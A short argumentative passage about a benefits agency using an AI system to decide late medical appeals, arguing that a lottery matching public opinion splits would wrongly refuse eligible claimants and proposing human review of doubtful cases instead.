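Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide whether to accept late appeals from people whose payments the agency has stopped. The law allows a late appeal for a good medical reason. A survey finds that 70% of the public would accept a certain kind of doctor's letter as proof, and 30% would refuse it. A lottery with those odds would turn away about 30 of every 100 people who send this kind of letter.

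The stakes are high, since someone without the payments may fall behind on rent. The refusal is also hard to reverse, because a person the system refuses may not realise they had a right to appeal. And at least one of the options is impermissible. If the letter meets the legal test, all 30 refusals are wrong. If it doesn't, the agency should refuse everyone who relies on it, or ask the legislature to change the test.

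Disclosing the lottery wouldn't justify it, because applicants can't take their appeal to another agency. Public approval wouldn't justify it either, because people who never expect to claim benefits could outvote those who depend on them, and legal rights exist partly to protect people from such votes. As a compromise, the system can provisionally accept every doubtful appeal and pass it to an official, without a lottery. The agency could still randomly select some of the system's refusals for an official to recheck, which would leave nobody worse off.
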